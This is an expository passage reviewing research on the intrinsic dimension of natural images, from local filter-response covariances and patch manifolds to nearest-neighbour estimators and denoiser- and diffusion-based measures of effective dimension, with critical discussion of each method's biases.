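A low-dimensional description can also hold within a small neighbourhood of a photograph and change from one neighbourhood to the next. Hénaff, Ballé and colleagues (2014), in *The Local Low-Dimensionality of Natural Images*, applied two oriented filters at every position in a photograph. The pairs of responses from the whole photograph form a roughly round cloud with long tails. Within a small neighbourhood, they often form a narrow ellipse close to a line, especially where the image contains an oriented pattern. The angle of the ellipse changes gradually across the image.

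In one control, they replaced the photograph with spectrum-matched noise. The responses were typically much less correlated, so the power spectrum alone does not produce the ellipses. In the other, they kept the photograph but randomised the phases of the filters, and the effect vanished again. The narrow ellipses therefore depend on both the image and the filters.

Hénaff and colleagues next searched for the filters that make these local clouds as flat as possible. For each neighbourhood $P$ they put the responses of all the filters at all positions into a matrix $Y_P$ and minimised

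$$\sum_P \|Y_P\|_* + \lambda\,(\text{reconstruction error}) - \mu\,(\text{diversity}).$$

The first term adds up the singular values of each matrix, which measure the spread of the responses along perpendicular directions. Keeping this sum small favours clouds that are long in only a few directions, and so have a covariance of low rank. The second term makes the filters keep enough information to rebuild the photograph, and the third prevents them from duplicating each other. With 4 to 12 filters, the search produced one filter for coarse brightness, one for the finest detail, and a set of oriented filters in between. Sparse coding also learns oriented features, but its dictionary is fixed, while the preferred directions here can turn continuously from place to place.

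To find out how much the local covariances capture, the team kept only a map of a photograph's covariances at each location, then adjusted an image of random noise until its map matched. The reconstruction was almost perfect when the map contained more numbers than the image had pixels. When it contained fewer, fine detail shifted slightly, but the image still looked almost the same as the original.

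For comparison, they kept only the variance of each filter. They used 10 filters in this test to match the 10 numbers per location that 4 filters give, which are 4 variances and 6 covariances. The reconstructions were much worse, so the covariances between filters carry information that the variances do not.

Shrinking the smallest eigenvalues of each local covariance to zero, with a threshold scaled to the local contrast, removed noise and preserved oriented structure. Raising the eigenvalues to a power below one, which makes the clouds of filter responses rounder, covered the image with artificial texture. A photograph can lose the directions in which its local clouds vary least without much visible damage. But these tests concern only the dimension of the cloud within one neighbourhood. The map contains a separate covariance for every neighbourhood, so describing a whole photograph may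 still take a great many numbers.

### From patches to whole images

According to Carlsson's survey, David Mumford, one of the three researchers who found the step-edge surface, concluded that the set of whole images cannot be usefully studied. Images can show so many kinds of scene that any manifold containing them must have a very high dimension, even if it is a tiny part of pixel space. Small patches therefore seemed more promising to him.

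The surfaces that researchers found describe a minority of the patches. Lee and colleagues kept the highest-contrast fifth of the patches they sampled, and half of those lie within 26 degrees of the step-edge surface, or about a tenth of the full sample. The densest set used in the search for the Klein bottle is a tenth of the high-contrast fifth, or 2 per cent of all patches.

The other four-fifths of the patches have low contrast. Dividing them by their contrast would amplify the camera's noise, which is one reason to leave them out. Lee and colleagues suspected that these patches follow a different distribution, possibly close to Gaussian, and said that a complete description would have to include them. They contribute little to the variance of an image, but if they are roughly Gaussian, they do not concentrate near a thin surface, and each patch could vary a little in every direction.

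Even if every patch lay on the Klein bottle, the set of whole images could have a high dimension. A 255×255 image divides into 7,225 separate 3×3 patches. Describing each patch takes four numbers, two for its position on the bottle and two for the mean and contrast that the normalisation removed. If the patches varied independently, their dimensions would add up to 28,900, or 44 per cent of the image's 65,025 pixels.

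Larger patches need fewer numbers per pixel, as long as they fit the same simple description. Lee and colleagues expected the dimension of a pattern to depend only on its complexity, so an ideal edge would trace out a two-dimensional surface and a bar of variable width a three-dimensional one, whatever the patch size. An 8×8 patch with a single straight edge would need 4 numbers instead of 64, two for the edge and two for the patch's mean brightness and contrast. But a larger patch is more likely to contain a corner, a curve or several edges, so a smaller share of patches should fit the simple description.

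Patches constrain one another. A straight horizontal edge across the whole 255×255 image passes through 85 of the small patches, which would need 340 numbers if they were independent. The entire edge needs only four, for its angle, its offset and the brightness on each side. The gradual change in Hénaff and colleagues' local covariances also suggests that neighbouring parts of a photograph are related. These relations save more numbers in an image of a wall with a few long edges than in one of a hedge, where the contours are short and most end within a few pixels.

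The distribution of patches over the Klein bottle does not contain these relations. *Topology of spaces of micro-images, and an application to texture discrimination*, a Stanford thesis, describes and compares textures by how often their high-contrast patches fall on each part of the bottle. This works without using the patches' positions in the picture. Positions do matter for the dimension of a whole image, because they determine which patches belong to the same contour.

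## Estimating the dimension of image collections

Whole photographs have too many coordinates for researchers to map their space as they did for 3×3 patches, so researchers usually estimate only the dimension of the set the photographs form, using the distances between neighbouring images.

### Counting neighbours

When points are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^d$. Doubling $r$ therefore multiplies the number of neighbours by about two along a line, four on a plane, and eight in a solid. Chandler and Field's relative dimensionality relies on the same rule, but it requires samples of many sizes. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, showed how to estimate $d$ from a single sample by comparing the distances from each point to its nearest few neighbours.

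Let $T_j$ be the distance from a point $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, and consider the ball around $x$ that just reaches the $k$-th. If the $k-1$ nearer points spread evenly inside the ball, each lies within a fraction $u$ of the radius with probability $u^d$, the share of the volume found there. The chance that $\ln(T_k/T_j)$ exceeds some value $s$, for a nearer point picked at random, is therefore $e^{-ds}$. This is an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$, so averaging the logarithms estimates $1/d$, and inverting the average estimates $d$:

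$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a photograph lie at distances of 8.0, 8.9, 9.4, 9.8 and 10.0. Dividing the largest distance by each of the other four and taking logarithms gives 0.223, 0.117, 0.062 and 0.020. Their average is 0.105, and the estimated dimension is the reciprocal of the average, about 9.5. If the distances were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, as they might be along a line, the estimate would be 1.2. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away.

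An estimate from one photograph is very noisy, so researchers combine the estimates from many. Averaging them directly overestimates the dimension by a factor of $(k-1)/(k-2)$, which is 2 for three neighbours. Levina and Bickel noted that dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ in the formula removes this bias. MacKay and Ghahramani (2005) instead proposed averaging the logarithms over all photographs and inverting once at the end.

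### Estimates for standard collections

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied MacKay and Ghahramani's version to seven widely used collections. The table gives the estimates for six of them at each number of neighbours $k$.

| Collection | Content | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
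| SVHN | house numbers | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CelebA | celebrity portraits | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | everyday scenes | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | labelled photographs | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, so even the highest estimate is about 3,500 times smaller than the ambient dimension.

Most of the increase in the estimates as the neighbour count rises looks like an artefact of the calculation, because it closely follows the factor $(k-2)/(k-1)$, which is 0.5 for three neighbours, 0.75 for five, 0.89 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. Dividing the estimates by this factor gives 52, 51, 48 and 45 for ImageNet, and 26, 28, 28 and 27 for CIFAR-10. The formula printed by Pope and colleagues lacks this factor, but the numbers fit a calculation that applies both remedies, which overcorrects. If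 so, the range of 26 to 43 for ImageNet is not a measure of uncertainty, and the estimate hardly depends on the neighbour count.

No one knows the true dimension of ImageNet, so Pope and colleagues also tested the method on pictures whose dimension has a known ceiling. BigGAN is a generator, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture. They used it to make pictures of one dog breed, the basenji, while holding all but a few of the inputs at zero. The operations inside the network can fold or flatten a set of points but cannot add dimensions to it, so pictures made from 8 free inputs have at most 8 dimensions. With 10,000 pictures and 20 neighbours, the estimates were:

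| Free inputs | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

In a separate run with 10 free inputs, the estimates for basenjis settled around 10, which Pope and colleagues took as support for the method. In the table, however, the estimates for 4 to 16 inputs exceed the number of inputs, which the true dimension cannot do, and at 8 inputs the excess is nearly half. Beyond 32 inputs the estimate levels off, and it is no higher at 128 inputs than at 64. This may be partly because some of the generator's inputs barely affect the picture, but 10,000 pictures are also very few for a set with dozens of dimensions. The ImageNet estimate of 43 comes from over a million pictures and is higher than every estimate in the table, so this test does not validate it.

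In a second test, Pope and colleagues added noise to the real photographs in CIFAR-10. The noise varied independently in 256 directions, so the collection then had at least 256 dimensions, but the estimate based on five nearest neighbours rose only from 21 to 28. Noise in 2,560 directions raised it to 197.

### A different dimension for each class

A single estimate for a whole collection is easiest to interpret if the dimension is the same everywhere, as it must be on a manifold. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, doubted that it is, because a handwritten 8 seems to have more ways to vary than a 1. When they estimated the dimension of each class separately in six collections, the estimates varied widely between classes in every collection except SVHN, which contains images of house numbers.

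To check whether the differences between classes were due to chance, they drew random subsets of 1,000 images from each class (300 for CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per class) and estimated the dimension again for each of 11 subsets. Except in SVHN, the estimates varied much less between subsets of the same class than between classes.

Separate surfaces count as one manifold only if they all have the same dimension, so these estimates contradict the idea of a single manifold. Brown and colleagues instead propose a union of manifolds, in which separate curved surfaces each have their own dimension.

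Brown and colleagues also tested whether the surfaces are separate. A generator of the kind they used maps its inputs continuously to pictures, so it cannot produce two separate groups without also producing some pictures in between. They trained one generator per class and compared these with a single generator for the whole collection, using the same total computation. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better, the separate generators scored 13.5 on MNIST against 19.1 for the single one, and 133 on CIFAR-10 against 147. Splitting these two collections at random made the scores worse. On CIFAR-100 the single generator did better, scoring 145 against 210 for the separate ones, which they attribute to the small number of images per class.

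They consider disconnected classes the simplest explanation for the improvement. However, generating only horses is easier even if a chain of photographs connects horses to ships. The differences in estimated dimension are stronger evidence, but they could still reflect differences in how evenly each class's images are spread over its surface or how noisy the images are. Drawing subsets rules out chance, but not a bias that affects some classes more than others.

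When parts of an image collection differ in dimension, a single estimate for the whole collection may match none of them. Brown and colleagues generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers by varying all 120 inputs of a generator, and 64,000 more by varying only one. The estimates were 22 for the first set and 3 for the second, although pictures made by varying one input lie on a curve, which has only one dimension. The estimate for both sets together was 5. The formula averages the inverses of the dimensions, and the inverse of the average of 1/22 and 1/3 is about 5.3, so the less varied set largely determines the result.

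### Disagreement between methods

Methods already disagreed widely on the pictures of the sculpted face, with estimates from 3.5 to 25.7 for a set whose dimension is three. Levina and Bickel obtained 4.3 for the same pictures and argued that about four was reasonable, since a flat picture of a turning head needs more than one basis image. But the number of basis images measures the linear dimension, and pictures that depend smoothly on three numbers form a set of at most three dimensions, however many basis images they need. The excess over three more likely comes from the small sample, since 698 pictures spread over three dimensions amount to fewer than nine along each axis.

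*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, the source of that range, also compared its eight methods on 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1. Six methods gave estimates between 7.9 and 13.0. Local PCA, which finds the principal components of each small neighbourhood and counts those whose variance exceeds 5 per cent of the largest, gave 15.4. CA-PCA, which adjusts local PCA for curvature, gave 84.7.

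CA-PCA had been one of the best methods on artificial shapes of known dimension. The survey suggests it fails on the digits because they have far more pixels than the shapes had coordinates, and the many small variances add up. The survey's own runs of DanCo, another method, gave implausibly high estimates on real data, often close to the ambient dimension, so the survey reports figures from earlier studies instead. The expected range for the digit, 8 to 11, is also an estimate, so a result within it shows only that the method agrees with other methods.

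Pope and colleagues found similar disagreement when they tried three alternatives to the Levina–Bickel formula. For CIFAR-10, the four methods gave 7, 11, 21 and 96. One of them, TwoNN, uses only the distances to the two nearest neighbours, and gave a higher dimension for handwritten digits (15) than for photographs (11). Pope and colleagues preferred the Levina–Bickel formula because it was the most accurate on pictures generated from 10 free inputs. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues note in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) that there is little guidance on using the many available estimators reliably.

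### Why the estimates are biased

The number of points within distance $r$ of a given point grows as $r^d$ only if the region is nearly flat and evenly filled. The nearest neighbours are often too far away for this to hold, as in Chandler and Field's test on white noise. For example, if 500 points are scattered evenly over a 20-dimensional sphere, only four or five others, on average, lie within one radius of a given point. At that distance, the sphere's curvature makes the count grow as about the 15th power of distance instead of the 20th. With 500 points, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* found that the Levina–Bickel formula gave estimates of 13.5 for a 20-dimensional sphere, 8.3 for a 10-dimensional one and 4.8 for a five-dimensional one.

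Estimates fall further below the true dimension as that dimension grows. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* demonstrated this for both the Levina–Bickel formula and TwoNN, using 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of increasing dimension. More data helps slowly, because halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about $2^d$ times as many points, or about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. Calibrating on data of known dimension does not fully correct the bias either because, as Levina and Bickel pointed out, the bias depends on how the points are distributed and every sample size would need its own calibration curve.

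Uneven density also causes errors. If the nearest neighbour in the worked example were a near-duplicate at a distance of 0.1 instead of 8.0, the estimate would fall from 9.5 to 0.8. Collections with consecutive video frames or repeated shots of one object can contain many such pairs. In the survey's tests on artificial shapes, sampling some regions more heavily than others generally made the estimates worse, especially in high dimensions.

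Noise usually raises the estimate. Independent noise in many pixels adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, which makes the distances to near and far neighbours more similar. Adding 100 to each squared distance in the worked example raises the estimate from 9.5 to about 21.

The low-light photographs in *3L-D* show how noise affects dimension estimates, because the camera recorded exactly the same scenes at every light level. *3L-D* reports estimates of 2 to 3 for daylight images, about 7 at the second level below daylight, about 20 at the third, and 31 to 36 at the darkest. Since the scenes are the same, the increase comes from noise. If that noise were independent in every pixel, the true dimension would be the number of pixels, which is far above 36. Collecting more noisy photographs does not help, because noise accounts for more of the distance between closer neighbours,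 as on the noisy scroll. The daylight estimates are low because the images are video frames of scale models, and consecutive frames are very similar.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* challenges, for the activity inside neural networks, the common assumption that the estimates can be compared with one another even though they are too low. Most networks consist of steps that can stretch distances only by a limited factor, and such steps cannot raise the dimension of a set. The number of free inputs limits the dimension of BigGAN's pictures for the same reason. Yet the estimated dimension of ImageNet pictures typically rises through a network's early layers before it falls, even within a single class. According to the paper, the estimate rises because the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which moves their ratios towards one.

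The estimates can therefore rise while the true dimension stays the same or falls. The proof concerns layers of a network, not different collections of photographs, but it means that estimates cannot in general be assumed to rank dimensions correctly. The paper also found that the estimates rise and fall with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions, which suggests that they partly reflect the covariance and not only the curved geometry they are supposed to measure.

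### What an estimate of 43 means

If neighbour counts around ImageNet pictures grow as $r^{43}$, a picture's 20th nearest neighbour is only about 7 per cent farther away than its nearest. These neighbours are mostly other photographs whose light and dark areas happen to fall in similar places, rather than the same scene with a lamp dimmed or the frame shifted by a tenth of a pixel. Finding neighbours at half the distance would take about nine trillion times as many pictures.

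The estimate therefore describes how a million photographs are spread out at the distances that separate them, and it gives little information about how many ways one photograph can change slightly. The leaves on a tree in a street scene could change in thousands of small, independent ways without noticeably affecting the estimate. Denoisers can be used to estimate dimension from much smaller changes.

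Storing a photograph could take more than 43 numbers even if the pictures lay exactly on a 43-dimensional surface. Recovering a picture from its coordinates would also require a description of the surface, which could be enormous if the surface winds. Autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, test directly how many numbers are needed.

The formula does not test smoothness, so the estimate alone cannot confirm the manifold hypothesis. It also varies with the collection. For images from pairs of ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32×32 pixels, Pope and colleagues obtained average estimates between 15 and 22, depending on the neighbour count. The sculpted face and the basenjis made from 4 to 16 free inputs show that such estimates can also be too high, although researchers often treat them as lower bounds.

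Small samples do not fully explain the low estimates. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs gave an estimate of 21, and adding noise in 2,560 directions raised it to 197 with the same neighbour count. The method can therefore detect when images of this kind vary strongly in thousands of directions, even though it greatly underestimates how many. The estimate of 21 thus indicates that, at the distances between them, the unaltered photographs vary mainly in far fewer directions than their 3,072 pixel values would allow.

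## Dimension that changes with the image and the scale

To find out how many ways a single photograph can change slightly, researchers add a little noise to it and measure how much of the noise a denoiser can remove. A denoiser is a function, often a neural network, that estimates a clean image from a noisy one.

### What a denoiser cannot remove

Suppose every clean point lies on a sheet of paper in three-dimensional space, and noise moves each point by a small random amount in all three directions. A denoiser that receives only the moved point can undo the movement off the sheet, because no clean point lies there, but not the movement along the sheet, because the new position is as plausible as the old one. If the noise has variance $t$ in each direction, the remaining squared error averages $2t$. Dividing by $t$ gives 2, the dimension of the sheet.

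The same reasoning applies to photographs. Speckles in a clear sky are easy to remove because clean photographs rarely contain them, but noise that slightly brightens one blade of grass is hard to remove because the result is also a plausible photograph of a lawn.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, turn this into a definition. The effective dimension around an image $x$ at noise level $t$ is

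$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t)=\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\|x-\hat x(y)\|^2\Big],$$

where $y$ is a noisy copy of $x$, $\hat x(y)$ is the best denoiser's estimate, and the average runs over many noisy copies. It counts the directions of noise that the denoiser cannot remove, and partial removal counts as a fraction. The best denoiser is the one with the smallest mean squared error. Its estimate is the average of all clean images that could have produced $y$, weighted by their probability.

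### From denoising to probability

The best denoiser also contains information about how probable images are. If $p_t$ is the probability density of noisy images, then

$$\hat x(y)=y+t\,\nabla_y\log p_t(y).$$

The gradient on the right, called the score, points in the direction where the log density rises fastest. The identity, named after Miyasawa and Tweedie, follows from the fact that $p_t$ is a sum of Gaussians, one centered on each clean image $x$. The gradient of the log of one Gaussian is $(x-y)/t$, so the gradient of $\log p_t$ is the average of $(x-y)/t$ over the clean images that could have produced $y$. Multiplying by $t$ and adding $y$ gives the average of $x$.

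A network trained only to remove noise therefore also learns the slope of the log density. Diffusion models use this to generate images. They start from pure noise and apply the denoiser step by step, moving towards more probable images each time.

### A Gaussian example

For Gaussian data, the effective dimension follows from the covariance eigenvalues. Take one direction in which clean images have variance $\lambda$. Noisy images have variance $\lambda+t$ there, so the slope of their log density is $-y/(\lambda+t)$, and the identity gives

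$$\hat x(y)=y-\frac{t\,y}{\lambda+t}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+t}\,y.$$

The denoiser shrinks every value towards the mean, by half if the noise is as strong as the signal. Its mean squared error is $\lambda t/(\lambda+t)$. Dividing by $t$ and adding up all directions gives

$$d_{\text{eff}}(t)=\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+t}.$$

A direction counts as nearly 1 if its variance is far above the noise, and as nearly 0 if its variance is far below it. The table uses 4,096 pixels and $\lambda_k=1/k$, which is close to the power law for photographs.

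| Noise variance $t$ | Noise relative to a pixel's own standard deviation | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 times | 8 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 times | 373 |
| 0.0001 | 0.21 times | 3,433 |
| 0.000001 | 0.021 times | 4,088 |

The cloud of points is the same in every row and extends in all 4,096 directions, but its dimension is 8 or 4,088 depending on the noise. A dimension therefore means little without a scale. No row gives the true value, because the eigenvalues have no gap that would keep the count stable as the noise changes. At $t=0.01$, only 100 directions have at least as much variance as the noise, and they contribute 69 to the total, while the other 3,996 contribute 304.

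The formula gives an average over images. For a Gaussian, the effective dimension at $t=0.01$ varies from image to image with a standard deviation of only about 8. If it varies much more than this among photographs, the power spectrum cannot explain the variation.

### Learning the probability of a whole photograph

Guth and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels. The network takes a noisy image and its noise variance and produces one number $U$, an estimate of $-\log p_t(y)$. They trained its slopes to match two targets:

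$$\nabla_y U\approx\frac{y-x}{t},\qquad \partial_t U\approx\frac{D}{2t}-\frac{\|y-x\|^2}{2t^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values. Matching the slope with respect to the image is the usual denoising objective, by the identity above. Matching the slope with respect to the noise variance keeps the probabilities consistent from one noise level to the next.

Denoising alone can leave the probabilities badly wrong, as Guth and colleagues showed with a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions. The Gaussians have standard deviations of 1 and 4, so nearly all samples lie in two shells, about 32 and 126 units from the centre. A network trained only on denoising learned how the density changes near each shell, but not how the two shells compare, because it had no samples from the gap between them. Strong noise merges the shells, so the other objective can compare them through the merged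 distribution. The network trained on both objectives recovered the true density. The overall constant comes from very strong noise, where the distribution is almost exactly Gaussian and its entropy is known.

To test whether the probabilities depend on the particular training images, Guth and colleagues split a set of colour photographs in two and trained a separate network on each half. With 10 or 100 training images each, the networks gave very different probabilities to the same picture. With 100,000 each, the probabilities were nearly identical. The networks needed the most training images to agree on the most probable pictures.

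The two networks' probabilities are nearly identical on a logarithmic scale. Guth and colleagues put the remaining error at about 0.1 decibels per pixel, which for 4,096 pixels is a factor of about $10^{41}$ in probability. That factor is small compared with the differences in probability between images, but far too large for estimating how often a kind of picture occurs. The agreement also doesn't rule out a shared bias, since both networks have the same design. Guth and colleagues acknowledge this, and point to the high probabilities their model gives to unseen photographs as a sign that the bias is small.

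### From blank backgrounds to dense texture

Guth and colleagues estimated an entropy of 4.2 bits per pixel for 64×64 grey images, which corresponds to about $10^{5,180}$ photographs out of $10^{9,860}$ possible images. Chandler and Field extrapolated a lower figure, 2.9 bits per pixel, for 8×8 patches, although larger images should need fewer bits per pixel. The two estimates come from different photographs, and shrinking a picture to 64×64 puts more detail into each pixel. An imperfect model also tends to overestimate the entropy.

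Individual images vary widely around the average. Across 50,000 test images, the highest probability density is about $10^{14,000}$ times the lowest. The same number of samples of Gaussian noise with 4,096 pixels would span a ratio of roughly $10^{170}$, whatever their power spectrum. Models that add up independent features also predict a narrow range. The photographs with the lowest density appear in the sample only because they come from regions that are larger by a similar factor.

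The most probable images show small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, and the least probable are full of dense texture. Changing the brightness hardly affects the probability, while lowering the contrast raises it. Any photograph can therefore fade to a uniform grey without becoming improbable, so any two photographs are connected through a blank image. This counts against Brown and colleagues' proposal that classes lie on disconnected surfaces, though fading to grey is a less interesting path than one that follows a turning head or a moving lamp. Moving in a straight line from one photograph to another, which mixes the two, usually lowers the probability sharply. Dense textures are the exception, because their mixture is another dense texture with slightly less contrast.

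The effective dimension varies just as much. Guth and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and measured the dimension around individual images at many noise levels. At each noise variance from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-2}$, the dimensions around different images span almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096. The dimension is low around images with blank backgrounds even at small scales, and nearly full around dense textures even at fairly large scales.

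The spreads in probability and dimension are not independent evidence, because an image's log density is, up to a constant, the number of missing dimensions added up over scales. Each missing dimension multiplies the density by 10 for every tenfold reduction in the noise's standard deviation. Reducing the noise variance from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-9}$ takes 3.5 such reductions. A gap of 4,000 dimensions between two images throughout that range would produce a density ratio of $10^{14,000}$, about the ratio computed with the network.

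Guth and colleagues conclude that these results challenge simple versions of the manifold hypothesis. Even a union of manifolds has a fixed dimension for each piece, whereas the dimension around a photograph depends on its content and on the scale. They also argue that the dimensions are too high to explain how networks escape the curse of dimensionality. The denoising errors they report for colour images, which have 12,288 pixel values, give a sense of the size:

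| Noise variance | Noise in grey levels (out of 255) | Share of the noise that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{0}$ | 255 | 1% |
| $10^{-1.5}$ | 45 | 8% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 8 | 27% |
| $10^{-4.5}$ | 1.4 | 60% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.3 | 90% |

With mild but visible noise of eight grey levels, the dimension is still more than 3,000. Dividing each of 3,000 dimensions into ten ranges and covering every combination would take $10^{3,000}$ examples, yet the two networks agreed after 100,000 examples. Guth and colleagues infer that the probabilities of photographs have further regularities that nobody has described.

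### Rounding and the smallest scales

Guth and colleagues warn that rounding pixels to 256 levels limits how meaningful their estimates are below a noise variance of about $10^{-5}$. Four of the seven powers of ten over which they found dimensions of every size lie below that variance. If the gap between blank and textured images is about the same at all these scales, more than half of the exponent in $10^{14,000}$ comes from noise weaker than the rounding.

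Rounding probably makes blank backgrounds look simpler than they are. A camera pointed at a white wall records slightly different values in neighbouring pixels, but in an overexposed or edited picture these values may all be exactly 255. The background then has no variation at any scale, which reflects the file as much as the scene.

At the smallest scales, the network is also far from the best denoiser. Noise with a variance of $10^{-9}$ moves a pixel by less than a hundredth of a grey level. Rounding each pixel to the nearest level would remove this noise completely, so the strict effective dimension of the stored images is zero. The network left about 98 per cent of the noise. Its answer may be more useful to someone interested in scenes, but it is not the effective dimension as defined. The best denoiser has the lowest average error, so the network's dimensions, averaged over images,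 are upper limits. The network had no training data for variances below $10^{-9}$, and its output there depends only on its design.

These problems matter less for noise variances between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, where the variation between images is still very large. In that range, the finding that dimension depends on content looks solid to the extent that the network denoises well, and Guth and colleagues found that it denoises as well as an ordinary network of the same design.

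Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Useful Noise*, used the model to compute the probabilities of artificial images, including fractals, random noise and the output of image generators. They then trained image-recognition networks on each set and tested them on real photographs. The closer a set's spread of probabilities was to that of ImageNet, the better the networks did, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between mismatch and accuracy. The correlation is based on only nine sets, but it suggests that the probabilities capture something about photographs that is useful outside the model. Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, extended the two-objective training to noise that affects some regions or frequencies more than others. Guth and Simoncelli also worked on this paper, so it is not an independent check.

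### Earlier estimates from diffusion models

Before Guth and colleagues, researchers had used diffusion models at very low noise to look for a single dimension. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) proved that when the data lie on a smooth surface and the noise is weak enough, the score near the surface points straight back to it. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds weak noise to each, and collects the scores of the noisy copies in a matrix. The scores span the directions perpendicular to the surface, so the number of singular values near zero is the surface's dimension.

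They tested the method on artificial images of blurred blobs with a known dimension of 100. It gave 98, while the Levina–Bickel formula gave 35 to 40 and a linear method gave 985. For handwritten digits, the estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, about five to ten times the Levina–Bickel estimate of 13 to 14 for the whole collection. Part of the difference arises because they report the highest estimate among many images. They argue that this is the most accurate one, because errors usually push the estimate down.

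Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, measured how fast the density at an image falls as the noise increases. Noise spreads probability away from a surface but hardly changes it along the surface, so a faster fall means more directions off the surface and a lower dimension. With $s$ for the score at noise variance $t$, the estimate is

$$d(x)\approx D+t\left(\operatorname{tr}\nabla s(x)+\|s(x)\|^2\right).$$

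In one test, the data lay on the surface of a doughnut and on a string running through the middle of its ring. At low noise, the method estimated a dimension of 2 for the doughnut and 1 for the string. At higher noise it estimated 1 for both, because from a distance a thin doughnut looks like a loop of string. Kamkari and colleagues therefore plot the estimate against the noise level and read off the dimension where the curve flattens.

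The procedure worked for simple images and simple networks, giving average estimates of about 130 dimensions for handwritten digits and 170 for small pictures of clothing. With U-Nets, the convolutional networks that image generators commonly use, it no longer gave sensible values. One possible reason is that the dimension of photographs, as in the Gaussian example, changes steadily with the noise and never levels off. But U-Nets caused trouble on the simple images too, so the estimate depends partly on the network.

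The ranking of images was more reliable. Kamkari and colleagues compared their U-Net estimates with each image's size as a lossless PNG file. The rank correlation was between 0.82 and 0.88 in four collections, while two methods based on nearest neighbours reached at most 0.44. Detailed images had high estimates and plain ones had low estimates, and Guth and colleagues later found the same pattern.

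Both methods can fail badly. In *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Osada (2026) tested them on artificial data known to have 900 dimensions in a space of 3,072. Stanczuk and colleagues' method returned 3,071, which is 2,171 too high and almost the full size of the space. Kamkari and colleagues' method was off by 8 when the surface was flat and by 783 when it was curved. Its formula adds up contributions from all 3,072 directions, and those from the 2,172 directions off the surface should cancel exactly. An error of 1 per cent in each of those, all with the same sign, would shift the answer by about 22.

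Osada estimates the dimension by counting the directions that lie along the surface. Near the surface, the log density is almost flat in these directions and curves sharply, with curvature $1/t$, in directions off it. A filter gives each flat direction a weight near 1 and each curved one a weight near 0. On the same tests, the error was 12 for the flat surface and 19 for the curved one.

The filter's cutoff has to fall in a gap between the flat and curved directions. Stanczuk and colleagues also need a gap, since they look for the largest drop between successive singular values. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) reports that the largest ratio works better than the largest difference, but that also requires a gap. Data made from a surface of known dimension have such a gap, but the Gaussian with eigenvalues $1/k$ does not, because its curvatures, $1/(\lambda_k+t)$,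 rise gradually. Success on artificial surfaces therefore does not show that photographs have a dimension to find.

### Low dimension as a working assumption

Designers of image generators often assume that images lie near a low-dimensional manifold. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) tests this assumption by changing what a network predicts. The network divides images into patches and represents each patch with 768 internal values. With patches of 48 pixel values, it worked well whether it predicted the clean image or a quantity that contains noise. With patches of 768 pixel values, it worked only when it predicted the clean image. The paper interprets this as a sign that clean patches lie on a low-dimensional manifold, while the noisy quantity fills the whole space.

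The experiment shows that clean patches are easier to compress with a narrow network than noisy ones, but this doesn't require the clean patches to lie near a manifold. A steep power spectrum could also explain the result, because a few hundred numbers would then describe most of the variance of clean patches but not of white noise.

In *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026) use the low-dimensional assumption to explain why a denoiser can work without being given the noise level. If images occupy few dimensions, most directions contain only noise, so the noise level can be estimated from the average size of the noise in those directions. In a simulation with two-dimensional data, image generation failed when the surrounding space also had two dimensions and succeeded when it had 500.

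Their proof defines dimension at a scale $r_0$ as $1+\ln N(r_0)$, where $N(r_0)$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $r_0$ that cover the data. A set that fills every dimension can therefore still count as low-dimensional if it is thin relative to $r_0$. The proof requires a very small scale, the final noise variance divided by the product of the starting standard deviation and $\sqrt{D}$. For 64×64 greyscale images, with noise whose standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.01, $r_0$ is about $1.6\times10^{-6}$.

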